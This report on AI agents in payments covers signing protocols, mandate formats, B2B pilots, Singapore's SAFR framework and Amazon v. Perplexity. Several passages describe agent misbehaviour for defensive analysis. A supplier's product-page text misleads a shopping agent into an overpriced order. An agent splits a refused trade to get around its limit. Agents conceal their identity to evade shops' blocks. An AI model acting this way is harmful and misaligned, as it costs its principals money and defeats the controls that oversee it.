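The software vendor first has to get its agent into a programme called Visa Intelligent Commerce. Visa vets the agent, and an approved agent gets its own signing key. Visa lists the matching public key in a directory it runs, so a shop that finds the key there knows Visa has approved the agent.

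The agent can then send the shop three kinds of signed information:

1. **What it wants to do.** When the agent asks for a page, it signs the shop's name and the page's address, together with the times at which the signature starts and expires, a random string and a tag. The tag "agent-browser-auth" means that the agent is looking at products, and "agent-payer-auth" means that it wants to pay.
2. **Whom it is shopping for.** If the customer consents, the agent can pass on an email address, a phone number, a loyalty number or a reference to a card that the shop already has on file, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025). The shop can use this to recognise Lang and fill in her details.
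3. **How it will pay.** The agent can supply payment details, such as a token that stands in for Lang's card number.

The shop can check the signatures itself or leave this to a company such as Cloudflare. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, lists the steps Cloudflare follows. Its software confirms that the request has a signature and looks up the agent's key, in its own saved copy or in the directory. It checks that the signature has not expired, that nobody has used the random string before and that the tag is valid. Finally, it reconstructs the text the agent should have signed and tests the signature against it.

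The random string, called a *nonce*, prevents *replay*, in which someone copies a genuine request and sends it again. Suppose the agent signs a request at 12:00 that expires at 13:00. A copy sent at 12:05 still has a valid signature, but the shop refuses it because it has already received that nonce. The shop can delete the nonce after 13:00, because it would then reject any copy as expired. The copy also fails at another shop or on another page, because the signature covers the address. Visa's protocol is stricter than Web Bot Auth on its own, which doesn't require a nonce.

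Visa's design is not yet fully compatible with Meunier and Major's draft, which requires every signature to have the tag "web-bot-auth" and so would rule out Visa's two tags. A request may contain several signatures, so an agent could send one for each design.

The agent signs the information about the customer with the same key that it uses for the request, according to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a third-party guide. The signature therefore proves that the vendor's agent sent Lang's email address, but not that Lang asked it to. An agent that confused two customers could put a valid signature on the wrong address, so Visa overstates what the signature proves when it says that the agent "has the user's permission to act". The shop has better evidence if the information includes something that another party has signed. The bank that issued the card can still refuse the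 payment.

A signature on the page's address also doesn't cover the quantity on the order form. If the supplier says the agent ordered 10,000 bearings and Lang says 1,000, that signature can't settle the argument, so they need a record of what she agreed to.

### Recording what Lang agreed to

Mastercard's Agent Pay recognises agents much as Visa's protocol does, using signed requests and its own directory. Mastercard and Google developed a separate format, Verifiable Intent, for the customer's instructions. Like the delegation tokens in the previous section, it links a person's signed instructions to a particular agent.

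Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, divides the record into layers. Each layer specifies the key that must sign the next one, so someone without that key can't add a layer.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company that provides Lang's payment credential | Her identity, the last four digits of her card and her device's public key | About a year |
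| 2 | Lang, with her device | Either the final basket and price, or her limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes for a final basket, 1 to 30 days for limits |
| 3 | The agent, if Lang set only limits | The basket and payment it chose | About 5 minutes |

The agent splits the third layer in two, sending the half with the basket to the shop and the half with the payment to the payment network. Both halves contain the same fingerprint of the basket, so the network can match the payment to a particular order without seeing what Lang bought. If she later disputes the order, someone can put the halves back together.

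Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, also produces signed mandates. In its first version, the shop signed an exact basket, which committed it to supplying those goods at that price. A user who was present then signed a "cart mandate" for that basket. A user who expected to be away instead signed an "intent mandate" that set conditions for the purchase, such as a price below $100 for a pair of shoes. A third mandate could show the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

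AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* reorganises these into one mandate for the goods and another for the payment, each with a receipt. The user can limit the goods mandate to certain shops and items. When the agent finds something to buy, it turns these "open" mandates into "closed" ones for a single purchase. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having fixed-rule code check a closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. The code would refuse a €9,500 payment if the limit were €8,000, whatever reasons the agent gave. The system that controls the key should also refuse to release overlapping mandates, so that the agent can't spend the same allowance twice.

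Both formats work best for limits that a computer can check. Under Verifiable Intent, software checks the amount, the shop and the recipient of the payment, but treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as information only. If Lang describes the bearings as "sealed, 20 mm", that description alone won't block an order for open ones. She would have to list the exact products she allows, which is hard if she wants the agent to find something new. The three layers also provide for only one agent, so they don't record the hand-over from the purchasing agent to the payment agent.

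### Which disputes the record settles

Suppose Lang complains about an order. A signed mandate would settle some of her complaints and only narrow down others.

| Lang's complaint | What the record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| She never ordered the bearings | Her device signed for this basket | Whether someone else had taken over her account |
| She wanted sealed bearings and got open ones | The basket she approved listed open bearings | Whether the agent had described them misleadingly |
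| The agent spent €9,500 against a limit of €8,000 | The order broke the mandate | Who bears the loss |
| The bearings never arrived | What the supplier had promised | Whether the supplier shipped them |
| The agent spent €7,600 on bearings the factory didn't need | The order was within the mandate | Whether the agent should have bought them |

The first version of AP2 includes a similar list of disputes and evidence, but only as a guide, because each payment network sets its own liability rules. Verifiable Intent does not cover how disputes are handled. Lang's rights as a cardholder come from the law, the card network's rules and her bank's terms.

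The last complaint is the hardest. Suppose the agent reordered bearings for a machine the factory was about to scrap. The supplier delivered what the agent ordered, at a price Lang had allowed, so it seems fair for the supplier to keep the money. Otherwise, any buyer who changed their mind could blame the agent. Lang might have a good claim against the software vendor, but the mandate doesn't show whether the vendor's agent was careless.

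AP2's designers want the user, the shop or the card issuer to be responsible in the vast majority of cases, and the agent only if it got a crucial decision wrong. In practice, someone else must pay for an agent's mistakes, most obviously its operator, but the designers don't list the operator among the responsible parties.

A shop can prevent some of these disputes by asking the customer to confirm. In one of AP2's examples, a customer authorises an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. Three kinds of seat fit. The shop can sell the cheapest or make the customer come back and choose. Asking gives the shop better evidence but may lose it the sale, and a customer who has to approve every purchase gains little from having an agent.

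### A valid signature on a manipulated order

An agent signs a purchase after choosing it, so the signature can't show what influenced the choice. Suppose Lang's mandate allows nine suppliers and up to €8,000, and the bearings she needs normally cost €6,000. One of the nine puts text on its product page that misleads the agent into ranking its €7,900 bearings first, and the agent orders them. The supplier, the amount and the signatures are all valid, but Lang has overpaid by €1,900. If the same text misled 200 buyers' agents, the buyers would lose €380,000 in total, though no single order would look suspicious.

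The mandate still limits the damage. A €6,500 limit would have stopped the order, though it might also stop a legitimate one after a price rise.

Manipulation could also affect the mandate. In AP2's first version, the shopping agent writes the intent mandate, including a summary of what the user appears to want, and the user signs it. An agent that has read a misleading page might propose the wrong product or an unnecessarily high limit, and the user might sign without noticing.

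The existing evidence gives only a rough idea of how often a shopping agent would fall for this. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 academic papers, protocol documents and other works on the security of agents that handle money. It identifies 12 routes by which a failure in one part of a system can cause harm in another, as when hidden text leads an agent to make an unauthorised transfer. Incidents or experiments directly demonstrate some of these routes, but the paper describes three as more speculative. It mainly covers blockchain payments and payments between programs, and largely leaves out card payments.

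This review describes possible attacks but doesn't measure how likely they are to succeed. The high success rates that Quadri cites came from attacks on undefended groups of agents, so they are little evidence of the risk to a shopping agent with a spending limit. Mao and colleagues call for a benchmark. A useful one would give an agent the same shopping task with and without misleading text and count how often its choice changed while staying within the mandate, because counting only the orders that broke the mandate would miss Lang's €1,900.

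### What Ant, Mastercard and Visa announced

On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) said they had begun working on a way to recognise agents across their networks. Ant International runs Alipay+, which connects shops to more than 50 digital wallets and banking apps.

The first, *operator traceability*, would link each agent to a "validated operator, cardholder, or business / organization". Because of the "or", an agent linked only to the software vendor would qualify, but the supplier would not learn that the agent was buying for the manufacturer. The validated business could also be a shell company such as Kestrel Automation.

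Under *shared certification*, someone would assess each agent against security and behavioural requirements. The vendor could still change the model after the test. The third aim, *continuous monitoring*, might help to catch such changes. The networks would keep evaluating each agent using data about its identity and transactions, and might notice a sudden change in its payments. They would be less likely to notice Lang's overpriced bearings, because the payment would look normal.

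None of these aims settles who pays when a certified agent makes a mistake, but traceability would at least help Lang or the supplier find someone to hold responsible.

So far, the three companies say only that they will "explore opportunities to work towards common principles". They plan to do this work in Singapore, through an industry platform convened by the country's central bank. They have not given a date by which a shop could use a shared certificate.

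Their separate schemes are further along. Visa has published its protocol with sample code and was admitting agents by October 2025. Mastercard's draft of Verifiable Intent also comes with working examples. Ant says it has rolled out its own scheme, the Agentic Mobile Protocol. Google's AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026, according to Mao and colleagues. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported a week after the joint announcement that Visa and Mastercard had also released products for managing the risks of agents.

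### The networks as gatekeepers

Visa decides which agents go into its directory. At the launch, it told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that agents had to meet its standards for "trust and reliability". It did not give the criteria or say whether it charged a fee, how many agents it had approved or how long approval took. Without the criteria, developers can't prepare their agents for approval, and outsiders can't tell whether Visa applies its standards fairly.

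An agent without Visa's approval can still sign its requests under the web standard, but shops may have little reason to let it in. Cloudflare said it would offer a setting that admits every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard, even at a shop that blocks most other automated visitors. This would be convenient for the supplier, but it could shut out the workshop that runs its own purchasing agent, even though nobody at the supplier, Cloudflare or Visa had decided that the workshop was dangerous. Correspondent banks excluded small banks in much the same way, because checking them was too much trouble.

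A gatekeeper must also be able to remove an agent quickly. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a key immediately. Visa can delete the key from its directory, but websites may keep using their saved copies. In the Web Bot Auth draft's example, a copy lasts 24 hours. A shop that saved the key at 11:00 could accept the agent until 11:00 the next day, even if Visa deleted the key at noon. Visa could presumably stop the agent's card payments sooner, since they pass through its network.

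Expelling an agent quickly is right when it is stealing from people, but a mistaken expulsion could cut off all of an agent's users at once, much as the freeze at Evolve cut off Synapse's customers. Visa could reduce this danger by publishing the grounds for expulsion and letting developers appeal to someone outside the company. If there is no sign of fraud, it could also give developers time to fix the problem before expelling their agent.

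It is not yet clear whether the networks will accept one another's approvals. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* reports that Jiang-Ming Yang, Ant International's chief innovation officer, told CNBC that an agent registered with Ant would not need to register again with Visa or Mastercard. According to the joint announcement, however, each network will keep its own verification and decision-making. The two statements can both be true if the networks share a developer's paperwork and test results but decide separately whether to admit its agent.

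Sharing tests but leaving each network to make its own decision would be a sensible compromise. Suppose, with invented figures, that each network's approval costs a developer $20,000, of which $15,000 is for tests that all three networks need. Three separate approvals would cost $60,000, but with shared tests the developer would pay $15,000 once and $5,000 to each network, or $30,000 in total. If the networks also copied one another's decisions, the cost would fall further, but one network's mistake in approving or refusing an agent would be repeated by the other two.

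VentureBeat raised the concern that Visa might favour large technology companies over start-ups, or come under pressure to block competitors' agents. Visa's answers have mostly been about technology. Rubail Birwadker, a Visa executive, said the company was working with Google, OpenAI and Stripe to make their systems compatible, and Forestell describes the protocol as open and able to coexist with others. But only Visa can add a key to its directory, so openness and compatibility don't help a developer whom Visa has turned down.

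Google and Mastercard have handed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, presents this as a step towards a common foundation for trust. The handover should make it harder for one company to change the format of mandates to suit itself, but it doesn't give FIDO control over whom Visa or Mastercard admits. The September collaboration could make admission fairer if the companies publish their shared requirements. It could also leave a developer who fails them worse off, because three networks that might have competed to admit its agent would apply the same test.

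Shops can also decide for themselves which agents to accept. AP2 expects companies to keep their own lists of approved agents for now. This would be unworkable for a shop with a million customers, but the bearings supplier has 200, and it can add the workshop's agent after a phone call to an owner it has known for ten years.

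## Business-to-business pilots and Singapore's framework for agents in finance

In autumn 2026, companies that already knew each other reported two pilots with AI agents. In one, a bank's agent exchanged currency at the request of a customer's agent. In the other, an agent pays invoices on suppliers' websites.

### Topping up a euro account

Hyundai Card, a South Korean credit card company, ran the currency test with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. Hyundai Card's agent had to keep enough euros in a Frankfurt account that Kinexys runs on a private blockchain, which only approved companies can use. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that the agent worked under a digitally signed mandate that Hyundai Card owned and managed. When the account ran low, Hyundai Card's agent could ask the bank's agent to buy euros.

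Wee Kee Toh, the global head of Kinexys Insights, told Daly that Kinexys handles such a request by verifying the agent's identity and authority and then comparing the request with the mandate. Only then can the bank's agent execute the trade, pass the request to a human or refuse it.

Suppose the mandate requires the agent to keep at least €2 million in the account and allows it to exchange up to $5 million at a time. A large payment leaves only €1.4 million, so the agent sends a request to buy €600,000 with dollars. Kinexys confirms that the request came from Hyundai Card's agent and that the mandate is still in force and covers this amount and these currencies. The bank's agent then buys the euros.

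| Request | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buy €600,000 when the account holds €1.4 million | Execute | The trade restores the minimum and is within the limit |
| Buy €3 million when the account holds €1.9 million | Pass to a human | The trade is within the limit, but the agent needs only €100,000 |
| Exchange $6 million | Refuse | The trade exceeds the limit |
| Buy €600,000 a day after Hyundai Card cancelled the mandate | Refuse | The agent no longer has any authority |

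The $5 million limit is an example from Kinexys, whose software would automatically reject a larger transaction, according to a Ukrainian news report (Rizhok, 2026, *JPMorgan тестує фінансові операції між ШІ-агентами без участі людей*). The other figures are invented.

Someone in Hyundai Card's treasury department should decide on the second request. A bank employee can see that €3 million is an odd amount, but not that Hyundai Card has a €3 million bill to pay tomorrow. The bank should phone the treasury employee on a number it already has, because a compromised agent would confirm its own request. The two companies must also agree what happens if nobody answers. If the bank refuses the request, it protects the money from a thief, but Hyundai Card might miss its payment.

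### A simulated trade between invented subsidiaries

The Korean news report *AI 혁신 '룰 메이커' 정태영⋯현대카드, 차세대 금융거래 기술 잇단 검증* (홍, 2026) describes a mock transaction involving euros, in which one fictional foreign subsidiary exchanged currency to top up another's account. Hyundai Card wrote the scenario and set the agents' limits and controls. Kinexys developed the agents and built the checks on their identities and transactions. Kinexys therefore seems to have verified an agent that it had made itself, which is much easier than verifying one from an unfamiliar vendor whose model and instructions it has never seen.

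The task also required little judgement. A fixed rule can top up an account whenever it falls below a minimum, and J.P. Morgan had already automated currency exchange and payments for BMW on the same network. A simple task is a good way to test the controls, because everyone knows in advance which requests the bank should refuse. But it can't show whether an agent would decide sensibly when to buy euros or how many to buy.

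According to Rizhok, the companies plan to test in the first half of 2027 whether agents can negotiate terms and make payments by themselves. Toh told Daly that later phases would also let an agent deal with several others instead of one.

Negotiation will need a different kind of limit. If an agent exchanges $5 million at a rate 0.5% worse than the market rate, Hyundai Card loses $25,000 even though the trade is within the agent's mandate. Hyundai Card could prevent this by also limiting how far the agent's rate can differ from the market rate.

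Kinexys has no date for a commercial launch. Rizhok reports that Toh considers liability and the rules for control the main difficulty.

### Paying an invoice that someone has already approved

The second pilot, which Visa, BILL and Billtrust launched in October 2026, involves real payments. BILL makes software that businesses use to pay bills, and Billtrust works for the suppliers being paid. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) describes the task they want to automate. A business may approve an invoice in its accounting software but still need an employee to visit each supplier's website, or portal, to pay.

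Suppose the manufacturer uses BILL and the bearings supplier uses Billtrust. When the bearings arrive, one of Petra Lang's colleagues compares the $7,600 invoice with the order and approves it. BILL's agent then goes to the supplier's portal, where Billtrust authenticates it through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the system of signed requests from the previous section. BILL then completes the payment. The agent pays with a token, so the manufacturer doesn't have to give it a shared login, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、法人決済自動化に向けた3つの新機能を発表 AI分析や不正対策・自動決済実証を推進* (2026). Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) reports that no human has to authenticate the payment at that point.

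| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The goods and the price match the order | The manufacturer's employee | Before the agent starts |
| The manufacturer should pay this invoice | The manufacturer's employee | Before the agent starts |
| Visa's programme should include this agent | Visa | Before the agent starts |
| The visitor to the portal is that agent | Billtrust, using Visa's protocol | When the agent visits |

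The agent has little left to decide, so if the employee approves a fake invoice, the agent will pay it, perhaps sooner than a person would have. Visa is separately piloting a tool for checking that suppliers are genuine and plans to make it generally available in 2027, according to FinWave Japan.

A supplier takes less risk when it accepts a payment from an agent than when it accepts an order. The bearings are already at the factory, so the supplier doesn't have to judge whether the manufacturer really wanted them, which is the hard part of dealing with a purchasing agent. The supplier might still lose the $7,600 if the agent paid with a stolen card and the cardholder's bank demanded a refund. An impostor who got into the portal might also see what other customers pay.

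This pilot could produce better evidence than the simulated currency trade because its payments are real. The most useful figures would be how many invoices the agent paid wrongly and how often a portal rejected it by mistake. So far the three companies have shown that a payment can go through from start to finish.

In July, Visa and the Chinese payments company Lianlian had announced a purchase in which the agent had more freedom. AAP's *Visa and Lianlian Advance Trusted B2B Agentic Commerce* (2026), a copy of the companies' press release, describes how Lianlian's agent identified what a business needed, found a product sample and bought it. This is closer to the bearings order, because the agent helped to choose what to buy. A sample is a sensible first purchase because the buyer can't lose much, but buying one cheap sample is little evidence of how the agent would handle a $60,000 order.

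### Singapore's SAFR framework

A bank that uses many agents needs a general way to decide which actions to allow. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a proposal it had developed with financial institutions and technology companies. The white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), covers agents that act on their own instead of only making recommendations. Such agents might start payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications, according to Fintech News Singapore.

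The white paper calls human oversight of each action "operationally impossible" because agents make so many decisions so quickly. The passage appears in *Financial Services*, a page by the software vendor Akka. For example, if an agent made 50,000 payments a day and a person needed one minute to check each, the bank would need about 104 people working eight hours a day. If software passed only one payment in 200 to a human, one person could check those payments in about four hours.

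SAFR puts checkpoints between an agent's decision and its execution. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), a law firm's summary, divides the framework into what the agent may do, how the institution assesses each proposed action before execution, and which records it keeps. The framework also addresses when to involve a human, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*.

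Suppose a bank applies this to small-business loans. It lets an agent approve loans of up to $50,000 but requires a human to decide on loans to businesses less than two years old. The agent wants to lend $30,000 to a bakery that opened 18 months ago. Software outside the agent confirms that this agent may approve loans and that the amount is within the limit. It then finds that the bakery is too new and sends the application to a loan officer, with the agent's proposal and the reason for the referral. The bank pays out only if the officer approves the loan.

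A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* presents this as a shift away from static oversight of models. A bank that tested its loan agent only in March would not notice that someone had changed the agent's instructions in June. A checkpoint could still stop a $70,000 loan, even if nobody knew about the change. But it would probably not stop the agent from approving $40,000 loans to established businesses that can't repay them, so the bank would still need to test the agent and review its results.

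Businesses also have less time to correct a mistake. Visa warns in *AI agents and security* that businesses that used to have hours or days to stop a fraudulent payment may now have minutes or seconds.

SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisors' expectations, and that it doesn't prescribe or anticipate future policy. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) says that Singapore's central bank "wants" banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent moves money. This is a fair description of the proposal, but a bank that ignores SAFR breaks no rule.

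The framework also mainly covers a financial institution's own agents. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the institution sets the limits its agents must obey. The bearings supplier would still have to take the software vendor's word that its agent passes through such checkpoints.

### What to record before the money moves

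Under SAFR, an institution would record each decision before the agent acts on it, according to Fintech News Singapore. The timing is useful because limits and models change. Suppose Hyundai Card lowers its agent's limit from $5 million to $3 million at noon, and an auditor later finds a $4 million trade from 11:58. The trade will look like a breach unless the record includes the version of the mandate that applied at the time.

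A useful record would also include the agent's identity and model version, the request, the result of each check, and any human who approved the request. The bank shouldn't rely on asking the agent for its reasons afterwards, because a language model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with what happened.

Refusals belong in the record too. If an agent asks for a $5.2 million trade, is refused, and immediately asks for two trades of $2.6 million, each smaller request may look normal. Together with the refusal, they suggest that the agent is trying to get around its limit, or that its owner needs a higher one.

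Each company would want its own copy of the transaction records, because the other might go bankrupt or change its account of events. They can compare the copies if every transaction has a shared reference number, which would have helped the banks that tried to reconcile Synapse's ledger. The companies could also exchange a digital fingerprint of each record when they create it, which would expose later changes but not a record that was false from the start.

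### From acquainted companies to strangers

In August 2026 Hong Kong was starting to test how financial institutions might identify the agents that act for their customers, according to PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026). Unlike most of the agents that SAFR covers, these come from outside the bank. But the bank should already know the customer, so it can phone them and compare the agent's requests with the account history.

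Kinexys had the same advantage with Hyundai Card. It could check the mandate against an account it ran itself and refuse to move the money. Billtrust was working with BILL and Visa before BILL's agent arrived at a portal. The pilots therefore show that companies with an existing relationship can enforce limits on an agent, or at least recognise it, but they provide almost no evidence that a company can safely deal with an agent from an organisation it doesn't know.

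Companies still have good reasons to start with partners they already know. They can agree in advance who pays for a mistake, which matters because the law on agents is unsettled. If something goes wrong, they can compare records to find out whether the identity check or the mandate failed. They can also begin with tasks whose correct outcome they know. Kinexys's plan to move from one counterparty to several fits this approach, and starting with unknown agents and $5 million of real money would have been reckless.

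Separate arrangements become unmanageable as the number of companies grows. If 200 buyers each made an arrangement with each of 50 suppliers, there would be 10,000 arrangements. With a common scheme, each company would join once, making 250 memberships.

Fraud software that blocks legitimate agents is another obstacle. Lev Brodsky, the chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, told Daly that the next step is to build know-your-agent checks into payment and anti-fraud systems. He expects agents to be limited to payments with prior human approval until such systems are common. That forecast seems reasonable for large payments, but a company may decide that occasional losses on small ones cost less than the approvals.

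A test of how portals handle unfamiliar agents could use the method of the shell-company experiments. With a supplier's permission, researchers could send its portal 200 agents it had never dealt with. Half would act for honest small businesses, and the rest would use stolen logins, rented names or shell companies. The researchers would count both the dishonest agents the portal admitted and the honest ones it rejected, because a portal could block every dishonest agent by rejecting all 200.

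## Amazon v. Perplexity and agents that do not identify themselves

Billtrust's portals can recognise BILL's agent because both companies want them to. Amazon, by contrast, is trying to keep out a shopping agent whose developer, Perplexity, refuses to label it. Perplexity is an AI search company that makes a web browser called Comet. A customer who is logged in to Amazon can ask Comet's built-in assistant for running shoes, and it will browse the site through her account and buy a pair.

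Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In August 2026 an appeals court rejected Amazon's main argument but did not decide whether a shop may require agents to identify themselves.

### An assistant inside the customer's browser

When a customer gives the assistant a task, it takes screenshots of what she sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser follows them. Every request that reaches Amazon comes from the customer's browser.

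Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant an identifying *user-agent string*, the line of text that identifies software to a website. Amazon could have used that string to block the assistant.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that about a year before the lawsuit, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using its AI agents, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. According to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that the complaint also accuses a Perplexity executive of falsely denying that Comet was "agentic", contradicting the company's own marketing.

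### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA prohibits deliberately accessing a computer without authorisation. Offenders can go to prison, and companies that suffer certain kinds of damage can sue them.

Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Perplexity also maintains that an agent has the same permissions as its user, so a customer who is allowed to shop on Amazon can have software do it for her.

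On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's password-protected systems and told the company to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start.

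The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. It reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was the person accessing Amazon, because the requests came from the customer's browser and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

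An earlier case, *Power Ventures*, seemed to favour Amazon. The Ninth Circuit had held a company liable under the CFAA for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but the judges had mostly discussed authorisation and had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers. The judges in Amazon's case also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes them as adding that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

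The judges limited their decision to this law and the way this assistant works. Because they found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon at all, they did not need to decide whether a customer's permission can replace the shop's. They said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but warns that Perplexity may still lose on other grounds.

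The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September to rehear the case, which went back to the district court. In the latest reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. That accusation could be important because the August decision depended on what those servers do.

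A website has successfully used contract law against scraping before. LinkedIn tried and failed to use the CFAA to stop a company called hiQ from copying public profiles, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with hiQ owing $500,000 and accepting a permanent ban.

Amazon's position is more awkward because the people who agreed to its terms and then used Comet are its own customers. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves these customers, since Amazon might now have claims against them rather than against Perplexity. He adds that people can't be expected to check whether they have permission to visit every website they use.

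### The customer's permission and the shop's

In a petition summarised by MLex (2026), Amazon told the Ninth Circuit that website owners are entitled, and "best positioned", to guard against AI agents that go wrong. This is Amazon's best argument. Suppose misleading text on a product page tricks the same assistant into buying the wrong item for 5,000 customers. Each customer would see one odd order, but Amazon could see all 5,000 if it knew which orders came from the assistant. Amazon would also have to handle the returns. A customer can risk her own money, but she can't accept risks for the shop or its other customers.

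The argument for Perplexity's users is that the assistant does only what they could do themselves. Similarly, a blind customer may use software that reads web pages aloud, and few people think a shop should be able to block it. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues in a brief supporting Perplexity that users operate the tool and that Perplexity itself does not access Amazon. Mozilla, which makes a rival browser, joined the brief.

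Customers also have a good reason to want an assistant that Amazon doesn't control. Amazon sells advertising on its pages and has its own shopping assistant, while an outside assistant might skip the advertisements or find a lower price elsewhere. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was trying to stifle competition (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). According to FindLaw, Amazon denies that advertising is its main concern and says that Perplexity's assistant would make shopping worse. Amazon could easily be trying both to limit competition and to protect the shopping experience.

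Amazon's security argument justifies requiring agents to identify themselves and removing those that cause harm, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse every outside agent, particularly when the shop offers its own. The customer's interest in choosing an assistant doesn't require the assistant to conceal its identity. A fair rule would probably require agents to identify themselves and stop a dominant shop from rejecting them merely because they compete with it. American courts have not adopted such a rule.

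In September 2026 Amazon asked Meta to stop its new assistant, Muse, from shopping in Amazon's store. Meta declined, so on 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse and warning its users that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's terms. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon compares such assistants to food delivery apps, which it says should let restaurants decide whether to take part. It reportedly plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026).

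### Why a website can't count on recognising an agent

Amazon evidently found some way to recognise Muse, so a site can sometimes detect an agent that doesn't identify itself. It might detect that a visitor reads twenty pages in three seconds or always clicks in the exact centre of a button. But a developer can make the agent harder to detect by slowing it down and varying its clicks.

Agents that run on a company's own servers can sign their requests, as Visa's protocol requires. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, explains in his briefing *Know Your Agent* (2026) that an agent inside the customer's browser may send the same cookies, account details and device information as the customer. He accepts that software can sometimes detect automation from a visitor's behaviour, but it can't reliably establish whether the customer authorised what the agent is doing.

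The share of agents that identify themselves is hard to measure because some agents look just like customers. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 orders, of which 100 carry an agent's signature and another 50 look automated. The shop knows of about 150 agents, but there could be 1,000. Companies that filter traffic for many websites can count more agents, but they also miss those that look just like customers. These companies sell tools for recognising and blocking agents, so they benefit if the problem looks large.

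Visits to American shops from links in AI services rose by 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but Loosemore notes that the number started out tiny and that most of the visits came from people doing research. The increase is therefore a poor measure of how much agents buy. Researchers could get better figures by asking volunteers to record which of their orders an agent placed, and comparing these records with the shops' counts.

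### Blocking the agents that give their names

A website can list the automated visitors it doesn't want in a public file called robots.txt. Modern Retail (2025) reports that in November 2025 Amazon used its file to turn away two OpenAI programs. One, ChatGPT-User, fetches web pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and the other supports OpenAI's search engine. Amazon had already taken steps against programs linked to Meta, Google and Perplexity.

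Amazon's robots.txt file cannot enforce its own instructions. A program that calls itself ChatGPT-User can check the file for its name and leave, but one that presents itself as an ordinary browser won't find its name there. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the programs Amazon wants to exclude can ignore the instruction. The file therefore works best against compliant developers, who cause the least trouble.

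Other shops block most automated visitors but admit those on an approved list, such as agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. This rewards an agent for identifying itself if it can get onto the list. For an agent that can't, this approach has the same effect as Amazon's file.

The incentive to hide can be strong. In a hypothetical example, a developer's agent attempts 100 orders and earns the developer $1 for each one that succeeds.

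| What shops do | Earnings if the agent identifies itself | Earnings if it hides | Penalty per caught order needed to make hiding unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit 20% of declared agents, catch 10% of hidden ones | $20 | $90 | More than $7 |
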